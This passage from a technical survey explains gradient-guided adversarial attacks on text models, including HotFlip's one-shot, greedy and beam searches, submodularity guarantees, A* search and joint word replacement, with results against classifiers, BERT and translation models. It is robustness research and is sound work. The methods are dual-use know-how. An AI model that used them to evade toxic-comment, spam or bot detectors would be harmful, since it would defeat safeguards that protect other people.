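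That may be right, but additive edits would produce the same result. For example, if a classifier keeps the correct label until its score has fallen by 3.5, and each edit lowers the score by 1, the attack stops after four edits. Undoing any one of them restores the label, even though the edits do not interact. Attacks that stop as soon as they succeed tend to leave texts just across the decision boundary, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

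Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested random changes more directly in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They rewrote test questions in the style of people who speak English as a second language, added typos, or did both. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LLaMA-3-8B lost 20.6 percentage points of accuracy from the rewriting, 19.1 from severe typos and 26.9 from both, less than the sum of 39.7. Guessing scores 25% on questions with four answers, so a model that has fallen from 69% to 42% has limited room to fall further.

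For ChatGPT-5.2, the accuracy table in the same paper gives average losses of 15.3 and 4.9 points for the separate changes and 19.7 points for the combination, which is almost exactly additive. The text of the paper reports a strong interaction for this model, but the table does not support it. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which another model grades the answers, the combined loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses for ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but smaller for Qwen2.5-7B. These are effects of many random changes on average scores, and an attacker who selects edits for their effect could see a different pattern. Still, it would be unwise to assume that interactions always have the same sign.

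### Estimating interactions from second derivatives

An attacker could try to correct the sum by computing the cross term. The full Hessian is far too large to write out, since a grid of 12,000 cells has 144 million pairs. But software can compute the product Hu for one chosen flip u with roughly the computation of a few extra passes. Hu has one entry per cell, like the gradient, and subtracting two of its entries gives uᵀHv for any second flip v.

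*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses this kind of product to correct first-order estimates of the effect of replacing an internal activation in a transformer. It splits the error into a quadratic part, which takes one product to compute, and a smaller remainder. The quadratic part is the curvature of a single change, the counterpart of ½uᵀHu, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the cross term would work for two edits to a text.

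One reason for doubt is that second derivatives are local too. For the simple classifier at z = 3, the cross term for two flips that each lower z by 4 is 0.72, while the true interaction is 2.43. The problem is worse for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As Janizek and colleagues point out, these networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of their scores are zero and a Hessian shows no interaction between inputs. If the attacker uses the usual loss, converting scores to probabilities still adds some curvature, but the Hessian does not capture any interaction that comes from a ReLU unit switching on or off between the old text and the new.

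Integrated Hessians replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation and averages second derivatives along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. Applied to DistilBERT, it showed a large positive interaction between "painfully", which might sound negative alone, and "funny". The averaging requires many derivative calculations, but an attacker with a short list of edits can measure the interactions instead. For 20 candidate flips at different positions, this takes 211 forward passes: one for the original text, 20 for the single flips and 190 for the pairs.

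Most attacks make an edit, run the model on the new text and score the remaining edits again, so that each new score includes the effects of the edits made so far. This is why Charmer, for example, measures the importance of every position again after each change.

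## One-shot, greedy and beam search over gradient estimates

An attacker who has scored each individual edit must decide how many edits to make before recomputing the scores. One-shot attacks use a single gradient to choose all the edits. Greedy and beam search compute a new gradient after each edit, which takes more passes through the model.

### The three procedures

A one-shot attack runs one forward and one backward pass on the original text, chooses all the edits from that gradient and applies them together. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues rank all flips in the text and apply the top r. If two flips put different letters in the same position, only the better one can count. In their translation work, they instead apply the best edit in every word, so the budget equals the number of words.

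Choosing edits word by word avoids sorting one long list and never puts two edits in the same word, where they would be especially likely to interact. But it edits every word, including those that hardly affect the output. Both versions are fast, and their main use is to generate examples during adversarial training.

Greedy search applies only the best edit, then runs a forward pass on the new text. If the prediction hasn't changed, a backward pass gives a new gradient, which the search uses to pick the next edit. The attack stops when the prediction changes or it has made r edits.

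The new gradient brings interactions into the scores. After a flip u, the gradient is approximately g + Hu, so the estimate for a second flip v becomes:

(g + Hu)·v = g·v + uᵀHv

The last term is the cross term, which a one-shot attack leaves out. Greedy search gets it for every possible v from one more forward and backward pass, without computing second derivatives. The new gradient is also more reliable than this formula suggests, because it comes from the edited text and so reflects any ReLU units the flip switched on or off.

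But greedy search chooses u without accounting for how u will interact with later edits. It can undo a poor choice only by using another edit.

Greedy search can also get stuck if it accepts only edits that raise the measured loss. Su and colleagues describe this problem in a version of HotFlip that attacks document search by looking for a better replacement at one position at a time. When no position's shortlist contains an improvement, it keeps testing the same candidates. Su and colleagues instead draw the shortlist from all positions at once. This helps when the old shortlist missed a good replacement, but not when raising the loss requires changing two words together.

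Beam search keeps b partly edited texts at each step. It runs a forward and a backward pass on each one, ranks the texts that every possible next edit would produce, and keeps the best b. Greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

Some of the b places in the beam can be wasted. Making edit A and then B produces the same text as B and then A, so an implementation that doesn't remove duplicates may keep it twice. Many of the top-ranked texts may also differ only in which wrong letter they have at one position. In *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, a doctoral dissertation that extends the HotFlip experiments, Ebrahimi (2018) allowed only one character edit per word and found that this made the beam search faster.

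*BeamAttack* (2023) is a word-replacement attack that ranks texts by the model's output probabilities. It goes through the words of the text in turn, and at each step it ranks the texts kept from the previous step together with the new ones, so it can leave a word unchanged by keeping an earlier text. If it ranked only the new texts, it would have to replace every word it reached, even when no replacement helped.

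### An example with three edits, then four

Suppose an attacker can make two of three edits, A, B and C, all at different positions, and must raise the loss by 1.0 to change the prediction. The true increases are:

| A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

A is redundant with both B and C, which strengthen each other. To keep gradient errors out of the example, we assume every estimate is exact for the text at which the attacker computes it.

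A one-shot attack chooses the two edits with the highest scores, A and B. Their predicted gain is 0.9, but their actual gain is 0.6, so the attack fails. If A and B were in the same word and C in another, the word-by-word version would choose A and C, for an actual gain of 0.55.

Greedy search applies A, then rescores the other two edits. B would now add only 0.1 and C only 0.05. These scores are correct, but A is already in the text, so the search adds B and also ends at 0.6.

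Beam search with a width of 2 keeps two texts after the first step, one with A and one with B. Adding a second edit to the text with A gives 0.6 or 0.55. Adding C to the text with B gives 1.1, and the attack succeeds.

Suppose there is a fourth edit, D, which raises the loss by only 0.2 on its own. Together with A it raises the loss by 0.6, with B by 0.5 and with C by 1.5, so the best pair is C and D, the edits that rank third and fourth individually. Suppose also that the attacker wants the model to be confident in its mistake and therefore needs an increase of 1.4. A beam of width 2 still keeps only A and B after the first step. The best pair it can reach is B and C, at 1.1, so the attack fails. A beam of width 3 would also keep C, and the next step would add D to reach 1.5.

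With exact estimates, beam search of width b always finds the best pair of edits if at least one of them ranks among the top b on the original text. If the higher-ranked edit is 500th out of 11,800, the search may need a width of 500. Larger sets are harder to find because every partial set must stay among the best b for at least one order of making the edits. Beam search will usually miss a set of three edits that has no effect until all three are in place.

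### How to rank the texts in a beam

A beam search has to compare texts that it reached by different routes. Let d(c, x) be the first-order estimate for edit c at text x, and let x₁ and x₂ be the texts after one and two edits. For a path of three edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues originally added up the estimates along the way:

score = d(c₁, x₀) + d(c₂, x₁) + d(c₃, x₂)

For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the estimates for the edits already made with the measured loss:

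score = J(x₂) + d(c₃, x₂)

They report that the second rule performed better, without giving figures. That rule requires no extra passes, because the search already has to run x₂ forward to compute the gradient there.

The two rules rank edits to the same text in the same order, since only the last term differs. The choice of rule therefore does not affect greedy search, but it affects beam search when the search must choose between edits to different texts.

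In the earlier example, one flip had an estimated gain of 0.9 and a true gain of 0.2, and another had an estimated gain of 0.5 and a true gain of 0.9. Suppose the beam contains both resulting texts, and the best next edit to each has an estimated gain of 0.3. The estimates sum to 1.2 for the first text and 0.8 for the second. With each flip's true gain in place of its estimate, the totals are 0.5 and 1.2. If the beam has only one place left, ranking by the sum of estimates fills it with the wrong text.

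More generally, let eₖ be the true gain from the k-th edit minus its estimate. Then:

J(x₃) − J(x₀) = d(c₁, x₀) + d(c₂, x₁) + d(c₃, x₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₃

The original rule leaves out all three errors, while the newer one leaves out only e₃. After 20 edits, the original rule leaves out 20 errors and the newer one still leaves out only one. These errors are unlikely to average out, because the search picks the edits with the highest estimates, which are more likely to be too high. Under the original rule, an overestimate stays in a text's score until the end of the search, whereas the newer rule corrects it one step later.

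Even the newer rule relies on an estimate for the last edit. An attacker can remove the error in that estimate by running the model on each candidate text and ranking the candidates by true loss. The beam search in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text models, does this, as does the HotFlip variant with forward passes that Gil and colleagues tested. This is practical only if the attacker first uses the gradient to narrow the candidates to a short list.

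### Counting the passes

A gradient-guided beam search expands b texts in each of r steps, so it needs about br forward passes and the same number of backward passes. These numbers don't depend on the length of the text or the size of the alphabet, because one backward pass gives the estimates for every possible flip.

A beam search that measures every candidate runs the model on each possible flip of each text it keeps. With L positions and |V| alternatives at each, that takes about brL|V| forward passes. For b = 10, r = 20, L = 200 and 59 alternatives, this search takes about 2.36 million forward passes, compared with about 200 forward and 200 backward passes for the gradient-guided search.

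The formulas slightly overstate the work because the search begins with one text rather than ten. The counts in the table correct for this. They also include a final forward pass on each finished text to check whether the attack has succeeded, and they assume that the attack uses its whole budget.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 2 | 1 |
| Greedy | 21 | 20 |
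| Beam of 10, ranked by gradient | 201 | 191 |
| Beam of 10, every candidate measured | about 2.25 million | 0 |

At 10,000 texts a second, the exact search would take nearly four minutes for one text and about three weeks for the 7,600 texts in the AG's News test set. Using gradients to shortlist 20 candidates for each text in the beam would add only about 4,000 forward passes to the gradient-guided search.

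Ebrahimi timed both kinds of beam search on sentences averaging 44 characters, with an alphabet of 80. The gradient-guided search used a beam width of 10, and the exact search used 5 because it was more thorough at each step. Both fooled the classifier on every sentence. The table gives the share of sentences that needed each number of edits, with the average time.

| Edits needed | Exact search | Gradient-guided search |
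|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59%, 10.3 seconds | 34%, 0.11 seconds |
| 2 | 29%, 70.2 seconds | 29%, 0.93 seconds |
| 3 or more | 12%, 705 seconds | 37%, 2.7 seconds |

The gradient-guided search was about 90 times faster on average than the exact search and needed about one more edit. Reducing its beam width to 5 made it 400 times faster, but it then failed on a few sentences.

The exact search tries every possible single edit in its first step, so its results show that one edit could break 59% of these sentences. The gradient-guided search found such an edit for only 34%, so it missed about two in five of the sentences that one edit could break, even though it could keep ten candidates.

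The exact and gradient-guided searches differ less in time than in number of passes. For a sentence of 44 characters, the first step of the exact search covers nearly 3,500 flips, but it took only about 94 times as long as the gradient-guided search. This is probably because hardware can process many texts at once and the gradient method has to sort its estimates.

### Results on text classification

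In the main HotFlip experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier on a tenth of the AG's News test set. They used a beam width of 10 and allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters. They varied how confident the classifier had to be in the wrong label for an attack to count as a success. Beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the texts even when the required confidence was 90%. Greedy search did worse, particularly when the required confidence was high.

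The average mentioned earlier, 4.18% of characters changed, is for a confidence threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, Ebrahimi reports 5.28%, or between ten and eleven edits in a 200-character text. Three in ten of the successful texts had only one or two edits.

Two controls in the dissertation indicate that most of this success came from the gradient. Making the same number of random changes fooled the classifier on 2.7% of texts. A beam search guided by random numbers instead of the gradient reached 6.2%, so keeping more texts helps little if the scores contain no information.

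Flips also worked better than insertions or deletions. On news items of up to 25 words, attacks using only flips succeeded on 99.39% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, with an average of 3.64 edits. Insertions succeeded on 82.92% with 3.95 edits, and deletions on 79.26% with 4.69. One likely reason deletions did worse is that an attacker can delete a character in only one way but can replace it with any other letter. Insertions offer as many letters as flips do, but their estimates add up more terms from the same gradient, which may make the ranking less accurate.

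Gil and colleagues give the clearest figures on beam width, from their attacks on a toxic-comment classifier. HotFlip needed 13.8 flips on average with a width of 1 (greedy search), 4.6 with a width of 5 and 4.5 with a width of 10. A wider beam takes more computation per flip, but a width of 5 needed so many fewer flips that each attack took only about 16% longer than with greedy search.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the about 15% of comments that mostly contained repeated profanities. On the other 85%, greedy search averaged 2.24 flips and the two beam searches averaged 2.18 and 2.16, so greedy search was nearly as good as a beam of 10. These figures imply that the repetitive comments needed an average of roughly 79 flips with greedy search and 18 with either beam.

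Repeated insults are probably redundant evidence, like "dull" and "lifeless" in the film review, so each early edit has little visible effect and gives the search little guidance. A greedy search that starts badly there may waste many edits before the prediction changes. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is a guess, because Gil and colleagues did not measure interactions between the flips.

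The details of the search can matter as much as its general type. In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) adapted HotFlip to the language models BERT and RoBERTa and compared the recommended settings with a version whose parameters and search procedure they had tuned. HotFlip could replace up to 15% of the tokens in film reviews of at most 100 words. With the recommended settings, it failed to change RoBERTa's prediction on 37.0% of the reviews, compared with 7.1% for the tuned version. For BERT, the failure rate fell from 22.8% to 4.5%. The tuned version also changed fewer tokens.

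The goal was to change the prediction with any plausible edit, so replacements did not have to preserve the meaning. The failure rates are therefore not comparable with results under strict synonym rules. But both versions of HotFlip ran under the same conditions, and testing only the recommended settings would have made the RoBERTa classifier seem much harder to fool than it was.

An implementation can turn a beam search into a greedy one by accident. TextAttack's recipe for word-level HotFlip sets the beam width to 10 and the number of candidates, "top_n", to 1. According to the documentation in the code, "top_n" is the number of replacements for each position, but TextAttack counts it over the whole text. Each step therefore produces only one new text, and the beam never holds more than one.

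The search may stop even earlier, because it has no other candidate if the top-ranked replacement breaks the recipe's rules on similarity or part of speech. The second-ranked replacement might have been acceptable, so a low success rate from this recipe would be weak evidence that a model is robust.

### Results on translation

Character-level translation models are easier to disrupt than classifiers. The usual measure of damage is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. Ebrahimi used a beam of width 5 to attack a model that translates between English and German. The attack lowered the BLEU score by at least one point in about 90% of cases, while changing fewer than 3% of the characters on average. Only one edit was made in 60% of the altered texts. Random changes also did far more damage than to the news classifier.

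For the one-shot attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues used transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, which a model translated into English. They made one edit in every word, chosen either by gradient or at random. The table shows how many BLEU points lower the translations scored after the gradient-guided edits than after the random ones. A negative number means the random edits lowered the score more.

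| Language | Flip | Insert | Delete | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.71 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| German | 2.37 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Czech | 1.78 | 1.20 | 0.32 | −0.23 |

The gradient gave a clear advantage for flips, where there are many letters to choose from. It barely helped with several of the other edits, and random swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-guided ones in German and Czech.

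A better attack can't stand out much in this test, because a typo in every word lowers the models' scores to about 4 to 7 whichever typos are used. On clean text, the same models scored 37.54 for French, 31.81 for German and 26.44 for Czech, with a slightly more thorough decoding method. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that attacks on such a fragile system should have a more specific goal.

One such goal is to remove a chosen word from the translation without changing the rest. The attacker raises the loss on that word only. For example, adding one letter and changing another turned the German "verdammt" into "öberdammt", which removed the word "damn" from the English translation, although other parts of the sentence also changed.

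For this task, Ebrahimi and colleagues used greedy search with a budget of 20% of the characters, and compared it with random edits.

| Language | Edits, greedy | Edits, random | Queries, greedy | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The average numbers of edits include only attacks that removed the word, regardless of how the rest of the translation changed. The query counts also include failed attacks. These counts are probably totals for each test set of about 1,100 sentences, since 2,300 queries would then be about two per French sentence, close to the average number of edits.

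The gradient is much more useful here than in the one-shot test because most edits to the sentence have no effect on the chosen word. The gradient shows which characters affect that word, while a random attacker can find them only by luck. Greedy search also did better than random edits when success required the rest of the translation to stay close to the original. However, the two attacks had comparable running times, because the backward passes and the sorting of the estimates took up the time greedy search saved by making fewer queries.

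Replacing the word with a particular alternative is harder, so Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of width 5 and ranked candidates by the true loss so far plus the gradient estimate for the next edit. In the easiest version, the new word was the model's second choice at that point in the translation. When it was the hundredth choice, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. One such attack changed "competition" to "throwaway" in the English translation by turning the German "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader would recognise.

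## When greedy search is provably close to the best set

On most of the toxic comments that Gil and colleagues attacked, greedy search needed only slightly more flips than beam search with a width of ten, but on the repetitive ones it needed about four times as many. Theory explains part of this difference. If the effects of edits have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible gain. Lei and colleagues set out to prove that two simple kinds of text classifier have this property. Ordinary classifiers don't meet the conditions of their theorems, and the guarantee weakens or disappears for them.

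### Choosing the best positions

Lei and colleagues describe a text as a row of positions, each with a short list of permitted replacements. The attacker picks a wrong label and tries to raise the model's score for it by changing at most r positions. For any set S of positions, f(S) is the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only positions in S. The task is to find the set of at most r positions with the highest f(S). Adding a position to S never lowers f, because the attacker may leave that position unchanged.

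Lei and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard by turning a known hard problem, subset sum, into an attack. Subset sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. For example, the list might be 4, 9, 13 and 20, and the total 29. We can build a four-word text in which each word contributes one of these numbers and its only replacement contributes 0. The score is minus the squared distance between the text's sum and 29. (The published proof maximises this distance, but the argument only works if the attacker minimises it.) The score reaches 0 only if the unreplaced words add up to exactly 29. A fast method that always found the best attack would therefore also solve subset sum, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

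Greedy search fails on this example. The four words add up to 46, and the best single change is to replace the 20, which leaves 26. Any further replacement makes the score worse, so the search stops. The right answer was to replace the 4 and the 13.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It doesn't rule out a fast method that works on most real classifiers, or one that always comes close to the best set.

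If the first-order estimate is exact, each position has a fixed value, the gain from its best replacement, and the gain from a set is the sum of its positions' values. The one-shot attack sorts the positions by value and takes the top r, so it finds the best set in this simplified case.

### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Submodularity is a weaker assumption than exact additivity. A function f is submodular if, for every set X, every larger set Y that contains X, and every position i outside Y:

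f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

This means that a position adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing that small set. Equivalently, no two positions have a positive interaction, whatever other positions the attacker can already change, so the condition allows redundant edits but excludes edits that depend on each other.

When f is submodular and never falls as the set grows, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Lei and colleagues take this bound from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978).

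Let G be the gain from the best set of r positions. At any point in the search, the gap is G minus the gain so far. Adding the whole best set to the positions already chosen would close the gap, because extra positions never lower f. By diminishing returns, the separate gains of the positions in the best set must add up to at least the gap. There are only r of them, so at least one closes 1/r of the gap by itself. Greedy search picks the position with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. After r steps:

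remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/r)ʳ · G ≤ G/e ≈ 0.37G

The guarantee is slightly better for small budgets, at 75% for two edits and 64% for 20. It also improves if greedy search may use more edits than the set it is compared with. With twice as many edits, greedy search reaches at least 86% of G.

### Two classifiers with diminishing returns

The first theorem covers a simplified version of the convolutional network described earlier, which keeps only each filter's highest score over all windows of words. Its output adds up these maxima with fixed weights. The theorem has three main conditions:

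- The windows don't overlap.
- The output weights are zero or positive.
- Every permitted replacement leaves each filter's response to that word at least as high as before.

The network also has no dropout, which randomly switches off units, and no softmax at the output.

The argument relies on the maximum having diminishing returns. As in the earlier pooling example, raising one window's score adds less, or nothing, once another edit has raised the maximum. Sums of such functions with non-negative weights also have diminishing returns.

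However, the stated conditions are not quite enough. Suppose one window holds two words and scores 0, while another window scores 1.0. Replacing either word in the first window would raise its score by 0.8. One replacement leaves the maximum at 1.0, but both together raise it to 1.6, so neither edit helps without the other. The published proof misses this case because it treats a whole window as one position.

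Allowing more than one possible replacement for a word causes a second problem, even with one-word windows. Take three filters that all start at 0 and have an output weight of 1. The attacker can replace word 1 with a word that scores (1, 1, 0) on the three filters or with one that scores (0, 0, 1). The only replacement for word 2 scores (1, 0, 0), and the only one for word 3 scores (0, 1, 0). With word 1 alone, the best total is 2, and adding word 3 leaves it at 2. With words 1 and 2, the best total is also 2, but adding word 3 raises it to 3, because word 1 can now switch to its other replacement. The theorem holds if each window has only one changeable word and that word has only one replacement.

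The second theorem concerns a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a hidden state. Here the hidden state is a single number h:

hₜ = φ(w · hₜ₋₁ + aₜ)

where aₜ is the contribution of the current word plus a constant, and the final output is y times the last hidden state. Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular if w and y are positive and φ is non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

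For example, let w and y be 1, and let φ cap values at 1 and leave smaller values unchanged. If two edits each raise a word's contribution from 0 to 0.6, either edit alone raises the output by 0.6, but both together raise it only to 1.0. Although the edits act at different steps, every increase passes through the same kind of flattening function before reaching the output. The proof also works when words have several possible replacements, because the best replacement at each position is always the one with the largest contribution.

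### Why the guarantee rarely applies

Few classifiers in use meet these conditions. A convolutional text classifier usually moves its window one word at a time, so the windows overlap, and training gives it both positive and negative output weights. Recurrent networks have many hidden units. For example, the LSTM that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512. The usual activation functions are not concave either. ReLU bends upwards at zero, and tanh and sigmoid are concave only for positive inputs.

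With two labels, a softmax doesn't change which edits greedy search picks, because raising the wrong label's score always raises its probability. If f is submodular in the scores, the 63% guarantee still holds for the gain in score, even though the gain in probability may not have diminishing returns.

There is direct evidence that the property fails in a transformer. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, measured the effect of two word replacements on a BERT sentiment classifier. Replacing a word with "get" raised the probability of the label "negative" by 2.92 millionths in the original text, and by 4.77 millionths after another word had been replaced with "cinema". The softmax doesn't explain the whole difference, since the gain in log-odds also grew, from 0.113 to 0.165.

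This shows that f is not submodular for that model. But the probabilities in the example are all around 0.003%, so it is weak evidence of how often larger violations occur or how much they hurt an attack. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) gives a counterexample for a similar function in attacks on image classifiers.

Without submodularity, greedy search may achieve only a tiny fraction of the best gain. Suppose two edits have no effect separately but raise the score by 1 together, and each of two other edits raises it by 0.01. With a budget of two edits, greedy search picks the two weak ones and ends at about 2% of the best gain.

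The guarantee also assumes that greedy search uses the true gain of every edit, but a gradient-guided search uses estimates. If the edit it picks always has at least a fraction α of the best available true gain, each step closes only α/r of the gap, and the guarantee falls to 1 − e^(−α). In the earlier example of a misleading gradient, the chosen flip gained 0.2 when another would have gained 0.9. If every step were that bad, greedy search would be guaranteed only about 20% of the best gain. Testing a shortlist with forward passes improves the guarantee by bringing α closer to 1.

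Even the greedy search in the theorem differs slightly from the one attackers run. To compute f(S) exactly, the attacker has to try every combination of replacements in S. With 15 replacements per word, plus the option of keeping the original, five positions allow 16⁵ combinations, which is over a million. Ordinary greedy search avoids this by choosing one replacement at a time and keeping it.

Greedy search may achieve 63% of the best possible gain and still not change the prediction. If the score must rise by 1.0 and the best set raises it by 1.2, greedy search is guaranteed to raise it by only 0.76. The guarantee ensures success only when the best set raises the score by at least 1.58 times the required amount.

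Defenders can use the same calculation. If f is submodular and greedy search with exact gains reaches only 0.5, the best set can gain at most 0.79. The failed attack therefore proves that no permitted set of edits can raise that text's score by 1.0. It does not prove this for a model without proven submodularity.

### The submodularity ratio

A function that only slightly violates submodularity still gives a useful guarantee. The submodularity ratio measures the violation. Take any set A of positions already chosen and any set B of up to r further positions, and compute:

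(sum of the separate gains from adding each position in B to A) / (gain from adding all of B to A)

The ratio is the smallest value of this fraction over all such sets. It is at least 1 for a submodular function and falls towards 0 as edits depend more on each other. The proof changes in only one step, where the separate gains now add up to at least the ratio times the gap. For a ratio of at most 1, greedy search then reaches at least 1 − e^(−ratio) of the best gain. A ratio of 0.5 guarantees about 39%, and 0.1 guarantees about 10%.

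In the earlier example with edits A, B and C, greedy search gained only 0.6, while B and C together gained 1.1. Suppose all three edits together also gain 1.1. After A, the other two add 0.1 and 0.05 separately but 0.6 together, so the ratio is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. This ratio guarantees that greedy search achieves at least about 22% of the best gain, and here it achieved 55%. Such guarantees are often pessimistic because the ratio depends on the single worst combination of sets.

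Computing the ratio directly would mean checking a huge number of sets. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, instead derive a lower bound from the size of the gradient and the curvature of the classifier's output. When the output curves upwards between the two texts, their bound is essentially:

ratio ≥ (|g| + m·s/2) / (|g| + M·s/2)

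Here s is the number of changes, |g| is the length of the gradient over the changed positions, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvature. If the gradient is large compared with the curvature, the classifier is nearly linear over the distance of the edits, and the bound is close to 1.

For example, if |g| = 2, m = 0.1 and M = 1, four changes give a bound of 0.55 and a guarantee of 42%. With twenty changes, the bound falls to 0.25 and the guarantee to 22%. When the output curves downwards, Bao and colleagues give a different bound, which is positive only while |g| is larger than M·s/2. In this example, it drops to zero at four changes.

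This result covers any classifier with limited curvature, including many deep networks. But M is hard to compute for a deep network, and the provable values are usually so large that the guarantee is close to zero. The bound is probably more useful as an explanation of when greedy search works than as a number to report.

### Taking edits back

Another way to address the failures of greedy search is to let it correct its earlier choices. Liu and colleagues use a local search that can make a new replacement, undo an old one, or exchange one for another at each step. It picks the change that raises the score most and stops when no change raises it.

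In the example above, with a budget of two, the search reaches A and B, then exchanges A for C to get the best pair. When the fourth edit, D, is available, one more exchange replaces B with D and reaches 1.5, which a beam of width 2 could not.

If f is submodular, the local search of Liu and colleagues reaches at least half of the best score, provided at least one word has more than two substitutes. This is less than 63%, but the result also holds when some replacements lower the score. A more general version allows for violations of submodularity by subtracting a penalty. In their experiments, plain greedy search consistently had a lower success rate than local search.

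### Finding the cheapest attack with A*

In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) look for the exact optimum instead. They treat the possible inputs as points in a graph, with an arrow from one input to another if a single edit turns the first into the second. Each arrow has a weight, and the attacker wants the path with the lowest total weight from the original input to any input that the model gets wrong.

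One way to find the best set of edits is to explore inputs in order of cost, but the number of inputs grows too quickly. For a graph with four choices at each of 30 steps, Kulynych and colleagues estimate that the search would take 36 years at a billion inputs a second.

A* search is a standard algorithm that explores more selectively. It explores inputs in order of the cost so far plus a lower bound on the remaining cost, starting with the lowest total. If that bound is never too high, the first misclassified input that A* takes from its queue has the lowest possible cost. Any lower-cost attack would have a partial version in the queue with a lower total, and A* would have explored that first.

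For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attack needs. Suppose the score has to change by 5 and no weight is larger than 1.5 in absolute value. A flip removes one weight and adds another, so it changes the score by at most 3, and the attacker needs at least two flips. If all flips count equally, sorting them by their effect on the score finds the attack with the fewest flips. A* search becomes useful when some edits count more than others, or when a good edit can only be reached through a worse one.

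Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that detects automated Twitter accounts from features such as the number of replies. On 41 accounts, an average of 2.2 changes was enough to evade the classifier. A* explored up to 32 times fewer inputs than the search by cost alone.

Multiplying the bound by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster while guaranteeing an attack with at most five times the minimum cost. In practice, the faster search always found a minimum-cost attack, as did a greedy version that kept only one candidate and had no guarantee. When the attack also had to reach 75% confidence, the greedy version sometimes exceeded the minimum cost, but never by more than 20%.

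The problem is much harder for deep text classifiers. Dividing the score by the size of the gradient estimates the remaining cost, but if the estimate is too high, which can happen, A* is no longer guaranteed to find the optimal solution. Formal verification methods can supply valid bounds for some networks, but they require far more computation.

A valid bound may also be too small to help. When Kulynych and colleagues measured costs differently, the bound averaged 0.059 while each edit cost 1, and A* took as long as the search without a bound. For the 200-character text with 11,800 possible flips, a bound that always stayed below the cost of one edit would make A* examine all 69 million pairs before returning a set of three.

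## Choosing several positions together

Greedy and beam search add edits one at a time, so they can miss two edits that work only as a pair. Trying every pair in a text is usually too slow, but an attacker can try every combination at a few promising positions, as Lei and colleagues do for word replacements. Relaxation instead gives each position an adjustable probability for each possible replacement and uses gradients to change all the probabilities at once.

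### Every combination at five positions

The attack by Lei and colleagues works in rounds:

1. A backward pass gives the gradient with respect to each word's embedding, and the length of that gradient is the word's score.
2. The attack selects the five words with the highest scores.
3. It builds a text for every combination of permitted replacements at those positions, including the option of keeping the original word.
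4. It runs the classifier on all these texts and keeps the one with the highest probability for the wrong label.

The rounds stop when that probability passes 0.7 or the attack has used up its budget. The texts in step 3 form a joint candidate set, meaning each text may change several positions and the attack scores it as a whole.

In the earlier example with four edits, a beam of width 2 missed the best pair, C and D. The joint candidate set includes that pair if both positions are among the five selected.

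The method still chooses the five positions by single-word scores. A large gradient means the loss is sensitive to some change in the embedding, but the permitted synonyms may all lie in other directions. A word that has no effect until another word changes has a gradient of zero, like the second-highest window in the pooling example. The method therefore finds pairs only among words that seem to matter individually.

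With the full 15 replacements for every word, each round would test about a million combinations, as calculated earlier. The published algorithm does not remove weak combinations along the way.

The reported running times nevertheless suggest that the real sets were much smaller. For a 500-word article, exact greedy search tests up to 7,500 texts for each replacement, or 37,500 for five. A full joint set would contain 28 times as many texts, yet on news articles the joint method took about a fifth as long as greedy search. This is probably because 15 is the maximum number of replacements per word, and the attack rejects those that differ too much in meaning or make the sentence much more or less probable under a language model. If three replacements remain for each of five words, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, including those that leave some words unchanged.

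### Results with word replacements only

Lei and colleagues compared the joint method with first-order estimates alone and with exact greedy search, using the same lists of replacements for all three. They tested each method against a word-level convolutional network on fake-news detection, spam filtering and Yelp reviews. The table gives success rates, with reported times in brackets.

| Dataset | Words allowed to change | Gradient only | Exact greedy | Joint |
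|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 9.9% (0.13) | 26.2% (0.79) | 39.7% (0.26) |
| News | 20% | 12.8% (0.21) | 28.4% (1.46) | 45.4% (0.31) |
| Spam | 5% | 0.9% (0.03) | 5.1% (0.19) | 12.9% (0.07) |
| Spam | 20% | 3.4% (0.05) | 24.9% (0.33) | 45.3% (0.09) |
| Yelp | 5% | 4.2% (0.02) | 12.7% (0.15) | 20.7% (0.02) |
| Yelp | 20% | 9.1% (0.03) | 45.0% (0.21) | 55.9% (0.05) |

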